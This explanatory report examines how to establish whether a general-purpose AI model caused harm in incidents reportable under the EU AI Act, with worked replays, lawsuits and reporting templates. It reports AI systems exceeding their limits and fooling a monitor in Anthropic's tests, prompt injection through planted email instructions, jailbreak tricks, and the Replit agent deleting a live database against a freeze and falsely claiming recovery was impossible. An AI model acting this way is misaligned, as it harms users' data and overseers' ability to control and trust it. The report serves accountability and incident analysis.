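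The absence of safeguards and gaps in the instructions also mattered. The tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, which is standard for tests of this kind. Anthropic later tested one set of those safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that it would have blocked all three. The instructions did not specify which systems the models could touch. In one experiment, Anthropic told its internal research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty and reran it from the point where its original target became unavailable. The model gave up within four turns every time.

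A guard is not always a separate cause, because the model it monitors can contribute to its failure. A monitor that read Claude Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the surroundings were simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A provider in this position cannot attribute the failure to the guard alone, and an investigator who swaps the model should rerun the guard on the new output.

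Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it found a change in training that reduced it. It trained another version of Mythos 5 from a midpoint in the model's training, with more exercises in respecting limits. In simulated tests, that version had a median bias score of 2 out of 10, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to remove early versions of these exercises from the model's training. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

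### Deciding whether to report and what to repair

The reporting duty depends on whether the model was a cause. The Code sets no minimum share, so a Shapley value of 0.19 does not excuse a provider from reporting, and neither would 0.02 if other evidence showed that the model's answer led to the injury. In the chat and email case, both providers should report, because if each waited to find out whether its model was the main cause, the AI Office might receive no report at all.

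A root cause analysis, which the Code also requires, asks how much each change would have helped. Shapley values are a poor guide here as well. The sheet's value is 0.27, but correcting it while leaving everything else alone lowers the rate by 0.53. The eight combinations answer the practical question directly:

| Repair | Remaining rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.30 |
| Model only | 0.20 |
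| Sheet only | 0.09 |
| Model and prompt | 0.10 |
| Sheet and prompt | 0.05 |
| Model and sheet | 0.03 |
| All three | 0.02 |

Correcting the sheet takes the retailer minutes and is the most effective single repair for this question, but it protects only customers who ask about this limescale remover. Other shops' catalogues will contain other errors, and a model that repeats them can cause injuries with other products. The provider should therefore rerun the comparison with false sheets for other dangerous products before deciding that the retailer's correction is enough.

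## Judging cases where a person stood between the model and the harm

A dangerous answer injures nobody until someone acts on it. In the cleaning-products case, the customer read the advice, trusted it and mixed the products herself, so the model provider could argue that her decision was the real cause. The draft guidance gives that argument little support, since its examples of indirect harm all include a human decision. But the investigator still has to show that the output influenced what the person did, and can't test this by rerunning the person's decision 100 times from a saved state.

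### Professionals who rely on a wrong output

When a physician relies on a wrong analysis of a medical image, the best evidence that the analysis contributed to the decision is a record of the physician's opinion from before they saw it. If the first note reads "possible tumour, refer" and the note written after opening the analysis reads "scar tissue, no action", the analysis almost certainly changed the decision. Without an earlier note, the investigator can check whether the decision repeats an unusual error in the analysis, such as a wrong measurement.

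A hospital could also run a small experiment. Suppose 24 of 40 physicians miss the tumour when they see the wrong analysis, and 8 of 40 similar physicians miss it with no analysis. The formula for the probability of necessity then gives (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6, or about 0.67. This may understate the effect, because physicians who know they are in a test probably check more carefully than they would on a busy ward.

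In another of the draft's examples, a wrong low-risk classification leads a doctor to miss a condition that "otherwise would have been easily identified". That wording seems to compare the doctor with the same doctor working without the system. But the draft's but-for test removes only the malfunction, so the better comparison is with a doctor who receives a correct analysis, provided that a reasonably good system could have produced one. The the choice matters when a tumour is so faint that 36 of 40 physicians miss it unaided and 38 of 40 miss it with the wrong analysis. Compared with no analysis, the wrong one seems to have made almost no difference, but a correct one might have led most of the physicians to find the tumour.

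A physician who should have checked the image but didn't is a second cause of the harm, much like a guard model that misses a dangerous answer. The model stops being a cause only if the physician had already decided, ignored the output, or never saw what the model wrote. An example of the last case is when the model marks its finding as uncertain but the hospital's software leaves that out, so the physician relies on the software's version.

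### Users who act on advice

Ordinary users have less knowledge to check an answer against. Two lawsuits against OpenAI show how much the evidence can differ between cases. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a man alleges ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries.

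If the first allegation is true, an investigator should find that the schedule's dates and doses match the pills that remained, and a close match would be hard to explain in any other way. A delay leaves no such evidence, so the investigator would have to show both that the man would have seen a doctor sooner without the advice and that earlier treatment would have prevented the embolism. If there is a 60% chance that he would have seen a doctor sooner, and a 70% chance that earlier treatment would then have prevented the embolism, the chance that the advice made the difference is 42%.

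General disclaimers are weak evidence that a user didn't rely on an answer. OpenAI has pointed to an FAQ page that advises users to verify ChatGPT's outputs independently, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide*. Few people read such a page before asking a question. A specific warning inside the answer is much better evidence, because a person who followed the answer's advice probably saw the warning.

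### Wrong use that someone should have expected

The draft guidance covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes users' "wrong, unexpected use" and unexpected errors. The two rules are consistent if "unexpected" means that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the use. Wrong use is then inside the rule when it is foreseeable and outside when it isn't. Many cases are foreseeable in one respect and surprising in another:

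| Case | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| A user asks a shopping assistant about a medical symptom | Included, because people ask chatbots about anything |
| A user gets round a safeguard with a widely published trick | Included, because the provider could have tested for it |
| A user spends weeks inventing a new trick | Unclear: the attempt was foreseeable, the method was not |
| A doctor approves 200 analyses in an hour without reading them | Unclear: hasty checking is foreseeable, but perhaps not on this scale |
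| An outsider hides instructions in a document | Not clearly addressed: the outsider is not a user, and the user did nothing wrong |
| A deployer gives an agent more access than its task needs | Included if the product makes this easy; unclear if the deployer overrode a warning |

Two passages in the European Commission's draft support a broad reading of what is foreseeable. The draft treats a system as malfunctioning if it falls short of its documented performance, whether it is used as intended or misused in a foreseeable way. It also quotes the EU's rules on medical devices, which count a "use-error due to ergonomic features" as an incident. Those rules don't apply to AI systems as such, but the same reasoning applies to the hasty doctor. If the "approve" button is large and the image opens only after three more clicks, the product's design has made the error more likely.

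A provider's own rules are also evidence of what it expected. A company that forbids users to bypass its safeguards has foreseen that some will try. But if a general expectation that people sometimes deceive chatbots is specific enough, every misuse is foreseeable and the exclusion covers nothing. A better test is whether this provider, or a comparable one, had tested for or restricted that kind of behaviour before the incident. Including comparable providers prevents a company from narrowing its duty by testing very little.

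### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American courts have begun to consider such arguments in lawsuits over suicides, although these lawsuits concern compensation, not reporting. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died. Garcia alleges that he became addicted to talking to the app's fictional characters, withdrew from ordinary life and exchanged messages with one of them moments before his suicide.

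In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed (*Order*, 2025). At that stage, a court assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides whether they would support a claim. The Florida court therefore did not find that the app caused the death.

Three of its rulings concern the person between the model and the harm. In the first, the court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. It reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", which resembles a but-for test.

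The second concerned the companies' duty to the boy. The court rejected the argument that the defendants had a special relationship with him, because they did not have custody of him. It still found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, so the boy's own act did not end the case.

The third concerned warnings. In Florida, someone who doesn't read a product's warning label, or already knows the danger, cannot show that a failure to warn caused the injury. The defendants argued that Garcia had not described any history of heeding warnings or restricting her son's use of technology, but the court did not require one. It was enough for her to allege that she would have kept him off the app if she had known of its dangers, so the decision that a warning might have changed on this claim was hers.

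The claim against Google is the closest of these to a dispute over a general-purpose model in another company's product. Under the Florida law the court applied, a component's maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into the product and the integration caused the harm by making the product defective.

Garcia alleged that the model underlying Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google" and that Google contributed intellectual property, AI technology and essential computing services. The court found these allegations sufficient. It added that Google would not have been a component supplier if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to what Google had published. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports that Google's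 spokesperson denied that the company had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

The order doesn't make every model provider responsible for its customers' products. The court contrasted Google's alleged involvement with an earlier case about car seats, where designing the seats with the carmaker had not counted as substantial participation. A provider that sells the same access to thousands of companies looks more like the seat maker. It could still be liable if its model was defective and caused the harm.

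Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia, so her case will probably never produce a finding on causation.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, helped him to plan and offered to help write a note. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the family's complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

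OpenAI denied in its November 2025 answer that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Claims Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI relies on the full chat history, in which ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also says Adam told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it and that people had ignored his cries for help.

In case a court finds that there was a cause, OpenAI also argues that the harm was "caused or contributed to, directly and proximately, in whole or in part" by Adam's misuse, according to the filing as quoted by Futurism. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* gives the filing's full list of types of use, which also includes unauthorised, unintended, unforeseeable and improper use. OpenAI says Adam broke its terms by getting round its safeguards. The family's lawyer,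 Jay Edelson, replies that Adam used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that a death would have occurred without ChatGPT's replies, but they don't make it certain, and a vulnerable person may also be easier to influence. The referrals show that ChatGPT often responded appropriately, but a few harmful replies could still have contributed. Misuse is the weakest of these arguments for excluding the model as a cause, because the user's misuse and the model can each contribute "in part", which would be enough under Measure 9.3 of the Code.

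The family's lawyers also dispute that the user needed to trick the chatbot. TIME reports that OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines required the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm. Before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI changed them to say that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation", though it must not encourage self-harm. If training on the new guidelines made the model continue, the user did not have to bypass anything to keep the conversation going. An investigator with access to both versions could test this by replaying the important turns under each. If the alleged monitoring flags are genuine, OpenAI's own system had detected the use, which makes it hard to call that use unforeseeable.

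Extracts from either side can't settle this question. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that need more context, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. The company added in December that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

No court seems to have ruled on causation in Raine. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The court's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among the coordinated cases, and Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says these cases share the allegation that GPT-4o is a defective product. In October, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix,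 2026) reported four new private suits that the plaintiffs' side expected to join the coordinated cases. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately that week, and some of the complaints allege that its guardrails are easy to get around.

### Deliberate misuse and the marginal contribution

A person who intends harm and tricks a model into helping is to blame, but the model can still be a cause. The investigator can start by rerunning the trick. If one sentence, such as a claim that the question is for a novel, gets past this model's safeguard in 80 of 100 reruns but past a comparable model's in only 5, this model's weakness mattered. If the user needed 300 attempts and the same method works on every comparable model, the case against this model is weaker.

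The next step is to assess the model's marginal contribution, which is what its answer added to what the person could have done with a search engine, a library or another model. The argument for measuring it is that a but-for test requires a comparison, and a person who could have found the same instructions in two minutes may have gained almost nothing from the model. Without that comparison, providers would report crimes in which the model only repeated information from an encyclopaedia.

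Suppose that people attempting a certain fraud succeed 10% of the time with ordinary web pages and 30% of the time with any of four leading models. The probability that the model was necessary for a success is (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.30, or about 0.67, if the alternative was web pages, but zero if the alternative was another of the four models. Each provider can therefore point to the other three and report no marginal contribution, although together the four models have tripled the success rate. This is the problem of duplicate causes again, now across a whole industry, and it gets worse as models become more alike.

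California's SB 53 excludes a frontier model's output only if the public can get substantially similar information "from a source other than a foundation model", its term for a general-purpose model, so a rival's chatbot doesn't count. EU investigators could sensibly use the same baseline, though they would need to switch off the AI-written summaries that search engines now show above their results.

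The comparison should be with what this person would have done without the model, which may be much less than what was possible. Someone who asks a chatbot on impulse late at night might never have searched through technical documents. Evidence that the person had searched the web earlier, or had put the same question to other chatbots, would support the provider's claim that the model made little difference, unless those searches had failed, which would suggest the opposite.

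Comparing a model's information with what a search would return also fails to account for encouragement. In a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. The gunman could not have discussed his plan with a list of search results. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the plan and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting. These arguments concern knowledge and duty, and would not show that the conversations made no difference.

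The Garcia order draws a related distinction between general services and tailored help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the US Supreme Court considered platforms that the terrorist group ISIS used "just like everyone else". The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida found Google's alleged services different because Google had tailored them to one customer's needs. A chatbot has features of both, since anyone can use it but it writes each answer for one user's request. The order doesn't address that combination.

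### Instructions planted by an outsider

An outsider can make a model cause harm without using the product. In the EchoLeak flaw described earlier, the outsider only had to send an email with hidden instructions. The user may have simply asked for a summary of the inbox, so the draft guidance's exclusion for users' errors does not fit such cases.

A planted instruction also differs from the false product sheet. A shopping assistant has good reason to rely on a sheet for facts about a product, but no reason to follow an instruction in it to send customers' addresses to a stranger. The provider's argument that a model is supposed to rely on its documents therefore fails here.

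To separate the model's part in the harm from the attacker's, the investigator can rerun the case without the planted text, then rerun it with the text but a different model. Suppose the original model follows the planted text in 55 of 100 reruns and never acts that way without it, while a reference model follows it in 5 of 100. Then both the attack and the original model's weakness contributed. But the attacker may have refined the wording against the original model, and a reference model that resists this wording could follow another. The investigator should therefore also test the reference model with versions written to attack it.

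The scaffold needs a separate test because it may have put the email into the input in the same form as the user's request, without marking it as outside material. If adding a clear label lowers the original model's rate from 55 to 10, the downstream provider's design also contributed. In the remaining 10 cases, the model followed the email's instructions despite the label.

### Permissions and the Replit deletion

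With an agent, a person often makes the relevant decision before the model acts, by choosing what the agent may do without approval. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a programming platform. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted the live database after he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin restored the data despite a message from the agent that he could not. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases.

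The deletion required both the agent's access to the live database and its failure to obey the freeze. Masad's remedy suggests that the platform's design had given the agent this access, so it would be unfair to blame the case simply on a customer granting excessive permissions. Lemkin's instruction also limited the agent, but only if the model followed it, whereas a separate database would have protected the live data whatever the model did.

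Replay can mislead in such a case because removing the permission reduces deletions to zero for any model. The permission's probability of necessity is therefore always 1, whether or not the model behaved acceptably. The investigator should instead keep the permission in place and change the model, using a disposable copy of the database. Suppose, for example, that the original model deletes the data in 12 of 100 reruns and a reference model does so in 2. The original model's probability of necessity is then about 0.83. A provider with the trace could run this test within days.

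The instructions matter as much as the access. If Lemkin had asked the agent to empty the database, the deletion would have carried out his decision. If he had asked it to "tidy up" and never mentioned live data, his ambiguous request would have contributed to the harm. An explicit freeze makes it much harder to blame the instructions. To decide whether a permission was excessive, the investigator can compare what the task required with what the agent could do. An agent that had to repair live records would have needed write access, but probably not permission to delete the whole database without approval.

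The false statement about recovery was a separate output, and any harm from it also depended on what a person did. If Lemkin had believed it and given up, a temporary loss could have become permanent. Because he restored the data, an event like this would probably not count as serious harm to property in the EU. Under the European Commission's draft, that depends on whether the owner can restore the property to its former state and whether the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price. The second test is hard to apply to a database that has no purchase price.

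## Writing the report while the cause is uncertain

Replays and interviews can take months, but a signatory of the Code of Practice may have as little as two days to send its first report to the AI Office. The Code therefore divides reporting into stages. An initial report sets out what the provider knows so far, later reports update it, and the full analysis of causes is not due until the final one.

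### The deadlines and when they start

Under Measure 9.3, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, the deadline for the initial report depends on the harm:

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

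The shortest deadlines for the initial report seem to be for harms that can spread while the provider investigates. The deadlines don't follow the gravity of the harm, since the one for deaths isn't the shortest. After the initial report, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The deadline for the initial report is counted from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, not from when someone proves causation. Suppose that in the cleaning-products case the newspaper article appears on 25 October and names the shop but not the model. The provider's engineers find the conversation in their logs on 27 October, so the initial report is due by 11 November. If the article had named the model, the deadline would have been 9 November. The Code doesn't mention working days,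 so a provider should count weekends.

This starting point can give odd results. If the customer had died of her injuries on 4 November, the ten-day limit, counted from 27 October, would have left the provider two days to report the death. A provider may also know for weeks that its model was involved before it has reason to suspect that the model contributed. If the Code is read literally, the deadline may have passed by then. The Code makes an exception for "exceptional circumstances", but in both situations it is sensible to report at once and explain the dates.

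A provider can resolve an incident without knowing its full cause. To do so under the Code's glossary, it has to adopt corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The model provider has to act itself, so the retailer's correction of the product sheet would not be enough. Suppose the provider files the initial report on 11 November and completes its own measures on 18 December, including a model version that relies less readily on product sheets. It has to file one update by 9 December and the final report by 16 February 2027. The final deadline applies even if nobody has established what the customer would have done without the advice.

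Companies that have not signed the Code have no fixed deadline, but the Act still requires them to report without undue delay. They would probably struggle to justify taking much longer than the Code allows.

### The nine items without the deployer's records

Measure 9.2 lists nine items that a provider must report "to the best of their knowledge". The initial report must cover the first seven. The other two, the root cause analysis and the monitoring patterns, can follow, but the final report must include them. The last column below shows what the provider could write from its own logs and the newspaper, before the retailer or the software supplier has answered.

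| Item | Due | Entry without the other companies' records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Initial report | Conversation on 29 September; injury on about 1 October; end date unknown, as other customers may have received the same advice |
| 2. Harm and victims | Initial report | One customer in hospital with injured lungs, according to the newspaper; number of other victims unknown |
| 3. Chain of events | Initial report | Known from the model's input to its answer; what happened between the answer and the hospital comes only from the newspaper |
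| 4. Model involved | Initial report | Exact version, from the provider's request log |
| 5. Material on the model's involvement | Initial report | Complete input, raw output and any reruns; a list of the records requested from others |
| 6. The provider's response | Initial report | Measures taken and planned, with dates |
| 7. Recommendations to authorities | Initial report | Ask the retailer for the sheet's edit history; warn other shops that sell the remover |
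| 8. Root cause analysis | Final report at the latest | The harmful output, the input behind it and a provisional list of contributing factors |
| 9. Patterns from monitoring | Final report at the latest | Similar answers found in the provider's own logs |

The chain of events runs from the customer's question to the hospital, while the root cause analysis covers the model's outputs, the factors that "contributed to their generation", and any failure of the safeguards against systemic risk. The false sheet and the two-sentence limit therefore belong in both. The guard model's decision belongs in the chain. Because the guard acted after the main model had written its answer, its decision also belongs in the root cause analysis only if the guard counts as one of the provider's systemic-risk safeguards.

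The provider can often examine its own model without records from other companies. If its log contains the complete input, it can rerun the case with the original input and again with the false sentence corrected, then compare the results. If the supplier runs downloaded weights on its own machines, the provider has no log, and the provider's entry on the model's involvement may contain little more than the newspaper's account and a list of unanswered requests. The provider can still file on time, because the Code lets it record which information it does not yet have.

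The entry on the provider's response should be specific. Hennis reports that a Commission spokesperson called incident reports "not just a tick-box" and said providers must be precise about the measures they intend to take. "From 20 November, a filter will block answers that recommend combining bleach with an acid" would meet that standard, but "We are reviewing our safeguards" would not. A provider may hesitate to name a date it could miss, but according to the Code's fourth recital, information about future developments can change.

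In the report's recommendations, the model provider can suggest that an authority approach the retailer, which has no contract with the provider and may have ignored its requests. The supplier may also contact the AI Office directly, through a reporting channel that Mätzler says the Office has opened for downstream providers. The Office may therefore already have the transcript when it reads a model provider's vague description of its own part.

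Patterns found through monitoring would include other conversations in which the model recommended mixing cleaning products. If a customer received such advice and ignored it, that was probably a near miss. The AI Office is interested in this kind of evidence. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July meeting with the Code's signatories about how information on models' real-world behaviour could support monitoring after release.

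One part of Commitment 9 requires Signatories to give their incident work resources appropriate to the incident's severity and "the degree of involvement of their model". A minor role for the model can therefore justify a smaller investigation, but it doesn't extend a deadline or remove an item from the list.

### The Commission's template

The Commission published its template for these reports in November 2025, as a PDF and a Word file. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission said it wanted reporting to be consistent and transparent. Digital Policy Alert describes the template as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c). The template's fields follow the Code, so a provider that has prepared the nine items should have most of what it needs.

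The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says one would expect a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that the template has none. Readers need to know the report's status because a sentence that is acceptable on day 15 can be evasive in a final report. A provider can solve this by listing at the top the report's status, the date it became aware of its model's involvement and the date of the next update.

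The Commission's separate draft form for high-risk systems, published with the draft guidance on Article 73, handles this better. *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has boxes for the type of report and separate fields for the date of detection and the date the company realised the incident was reportable. Companies give the "likely causality" at the start and possible root causes only in the final report. The form is less useful for tracing harm to a general-purpose model, because no field identifies the AI model inside the system. The field labelled "Model" comes just before the catalogue number, so it seems to be for the product's model number.

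The high-risk form also lets a company close a case as a "non-reportable incident" and explain why. Model providers could be given the same option, which would make it easier to report early because they could correct the report later. For example, if the provider reports the chlorine injury on time and later learns that the scaffold had removed a warning from the model's answer, its final report could explain why it no longer considers the model a cause.

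The high-risk form ends with a disclaimer that filing it does not amount to concluding that the system "caused or contributed to" the incident. This goes further than the Code's recital, which says only that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares the recital with the EU's rules on reporting data breaches, where a report does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts remain about whether the principle will hold in practice. A model provider could reasonably add a similar disclaimer, as long as the report still states what the model did.

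Providers have had few public examples to follow. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information on serious incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

### The cleaning-products report on day 15 and at the end

By 11 November, the provider has its own log and has rerun the unchanged case 100 times. The other companies have not replied. Its statement about the model could read:

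> This is an initial report. On 29 September 2026 our model told a customer of an online shop to mix a bleach spray with an acidic limescale remover, and did not warn about toxic gas. The model's input included a passage that wrongly described the remover as safe to combine with bleach, and an instruction to answer in no more than two sentences. The model gave a harmful answer in 62 of 100 reruns with the same input. We think it reasonably likely that its answer led to the customer's injury. We do not yet know where the false passage came from, whether the answer reached the customer unchanged, or whether the customer would have mixed the products anyway.

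The final report can draw on the full timeline and the remaining reruns:

> In this final report, we conclude that our model's answer contributed to the injury. The shop's product sheet contained the false statement. Another company's guard model approved the answer, which reached the customer unchanged. Correcting the statement reduced harmful answers from 62 to 9 in 100 reruns. Removing the two-sentence limit reduced them to 30, and using a safer version of our model reduced them to 5. The model's reliance on the sheet, the false statement and the length limit all contributed. Their effects overlap, so these figures are not shares of responsibility. We remain uncertain whether the customer would have mixed the products without the advice.

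The report should also state how confident the provider is in each claim. The Code has no scale for this, so the provider has to define the terms it uses. Here "confirmed" means that a record or test directly supports the claim, "likely" means a probability above one half, and "unknown" means that the provider has no good basis for an estimate.

| Claim | Day 15 | Final report | Evidence still missing at the end |
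|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote the dangerous instruction | Confirmed by the raw output | Confirmed | None |
| The retailer's sheet was the source of the false statement | Likely; sheet and edit history missing | Confirmed | Where the retailer's employee got the statement |
| The customer saw the answer unchanged | Likely; session log missing | Confirmed | None |
| The answer was typical of the model with this input | Confirmed by reruns | Confirmed | None |
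| A safer version of the model would usually have avoided the answer | Unknown; comparison not yet run | Confirmed by reruns | Tests with other false sheets |
| The customer followed the answer | Likely, from the newspaper | Likely, from her account | Any record made at the time |
| A safe answer would have prevented the injury | Unknown; her account missing | Likely, at about 70% | Any record of her plans before she asked |

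The last row concerns the answer rather than the model. To estimate the probability that a safer version of the model would have prevented the injury, the provider can multiply that version's probability of necessity, 0.92, by the 0.7 in the last row. The result is about 0.64, compared with 0.47 when the alternative is the rival's model. The final report should give both figures and explain the comparison behind each, because only the first is above one half.

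### Common faults in reports

The four-weekly updates exist partly so that providers can correct their first account. Some providers may still wait for certainty because they fear having to retract a claim, but a careful initial report makes few claims that later evidence could overturn. For example, the provider can report that the model wrote the sentence in question, which will remain true whatever the retailer discloses. A careful report would leave out the claim that the retailer's error caused the injury, because those disclosures might disprove it.

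The term "root cause analysis" can mislead a provider into naming one cause, even though the Code calls for "factors" in the plural. "Root cause: incorrect product data" would be accurate but incomplete. It would hide the nine harmful answers that the model gave when it had a correct sheet, so the AI Office would have no reason to ask whether the model repeats other shops' errors.

Reports can also describe the product and leave out the model's output. "The shopping assistant gave unsafe cleaning advice" could mean that the model wrote the unsafe advice or that the scaffold deleted the model's warning. The provider should quote the relevant model output word for word, then state separately what appeared on the customer's screen.

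If the report doesn't mention a guard model, the reader can't tell whether the product had none, whether the guard passed the answer, or whether the provider never asked about one. For each missing record, the report should state whether and when the provider requested it, and whether the other company refused, failed to reply or no longer has it. The report should also mark redactions, because an unmarked redaction looks the same as an omission. The Code allows redactions where other EU law requires them, for instance to protect the customer's medical details.

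### The risk of too many reports

A low threshold could leave the AI Office with more reports than it can usefully read. If 15 providers each reported ten incidents a month and took six months to resolve each one, there would be 1,800 incidents a year. Each would need an initial report, six updates and a final report, for a total of 14,400 documents a year, most of them updates. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the Commission's AI safety unit. With that many people, each would have to read about 12 documents a month on top of their other work.

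The Code's grouping rule reduces that load. If similar incidents occur "within the reporting timelines", a provider may include them in the reports on the first one, as long as it meets the first one's deadlines. Twelve chlorine injuries in ten days could share one series of reports, but an injury two months later may fall outside the period and need its own. The Code doesn't define "similar". The best criterion is probably a similar model output with similar contributing factors, even across different shops, because grouping by shop would hide a model fault that affects many of them.

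A grouped report still has to state how many incidents it covers and where they happened, which are among the first things the Commission wants to know. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

The Code also ties a report's level of detail to the incident's severity, so a suspected minor contribution to one injury might need two pages, while a death might need the full transcript and every rerun. This saves more work for the provider than for the AI Office, which still has to decide whether there is a serious problem behind a short report. Neither rule stops providers from filing reports merely because their model was present, and only a sensible limit on the meaning of "indirectly" can do that.

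There is little experience to show where the threshold should be. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, and that nobody had comprehensively analysed when particular design choices are appropriate. Setting the threshold too low is safer than setting it too high, because the AI Office can count unnecessary reports but not missing ones. If too many reports arrive, the Office can see which were useless and issue guidance. The European Commission also says the Office will review the Code at least every two years.

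## Checking a claim that the model was not the cause

The AI Office may have no record of an incident because the model provider never heard of it, or because the provider concluded that its model was not the cause. That conclusion needs checking even if nobody outside the company sees it, because a dangerous model stays in use if the conclusion is wrong.

Providers have strong commercial reasons to deny that their model caused harm. A report could help someone who is suing for compensation, and it may draw the attention of other authorities. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) links to two later developments. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer crime law, and the US Federal Trade Commission reportedly demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.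 Customers may also leave a company whose model has hurt someone, and retraining a model costs far more than correcting a product sheet.

A provider's denial may still be true. The scaffold may have cut out a warning, or the router may have sent the question to another company's model. If an authority treated every denial as an excuse, providers would have less reason to investigate, since they would gain nothing from learning that their model was not involved.

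### Six kinds of denial

"This was not a model incident" can mean at least six things, and each needs different evidence.

| Denial | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Another component failed | Raw output without the harmful content, or a router record naming another model | Harmful words in the raw output |
| The user misused the product | A conversation showing a kind of use that nobody had tested for or restricted | Earlier tests, usage rules or monitoring flags that cover this kind of use |
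| The deployer misconfigured it | The setting's change history, and instructions that warned against the setting | A comparable model that behaves safely with the same setting |
| It was a research finding | Logs showing that only the researchers' own accounts and systems were affected | One affected outsider |
| The model was not on the market | Release records for the exact version, including previews | A released model that took part in the same event |
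| The harm was not serious | Medical, repair or service records | A hospital admission, or damage that nobody can reverse |

In making the claims about components, users and deployers, a provider disputes that the model caused the event. The claims about research, the market and seriousness are about whether the reporting duty applies, so they can be correct even if the model plainly caused the event. A provider should therefore state which claim it is making, because proof that a model was unreleased, for instance, is not evidence about what it did.

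People who deny that a model caused harm often correctly identify another cause, but the model may still have contributed. If the provider blames the deployer for giving an agent wide permissions, for example, the investigator should check whether those permissions were the default. If they were, the deployer only left them unchanged.

Calling something research does not by itself rule out a serious incident. If researchers show that a hidden instruction can make an assistant leak data, and a check of the logs confirms that nobody else has used it, there is no victim and so no serious incident, though there may be a near miss. But researchers can also release work that other people use. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who publish their work on platforms such as GitHub may be liable under the Act, despite its stated commitment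 not to interfere with science.

A claim that the model was not on the market depends on what counts as supplying it. The European Commission defines placing on the market as the first supply of a model, whether paid or free, for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A free preview for selected customers could therefore count. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transitional period. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, advises providers to confirm which of their models the rules already cover and document why.

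Claims about how serious the harm was are usually the easiest to check, because hospitals and repair firms keep records. Environmental damage is harder to assess. According to the law firm Freshfields, under the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems, organisations should consider the condition of the environment before the damage, and the duration, extent and reversibility of the damage. The comparison is possible only if someone measured that earlier condition.

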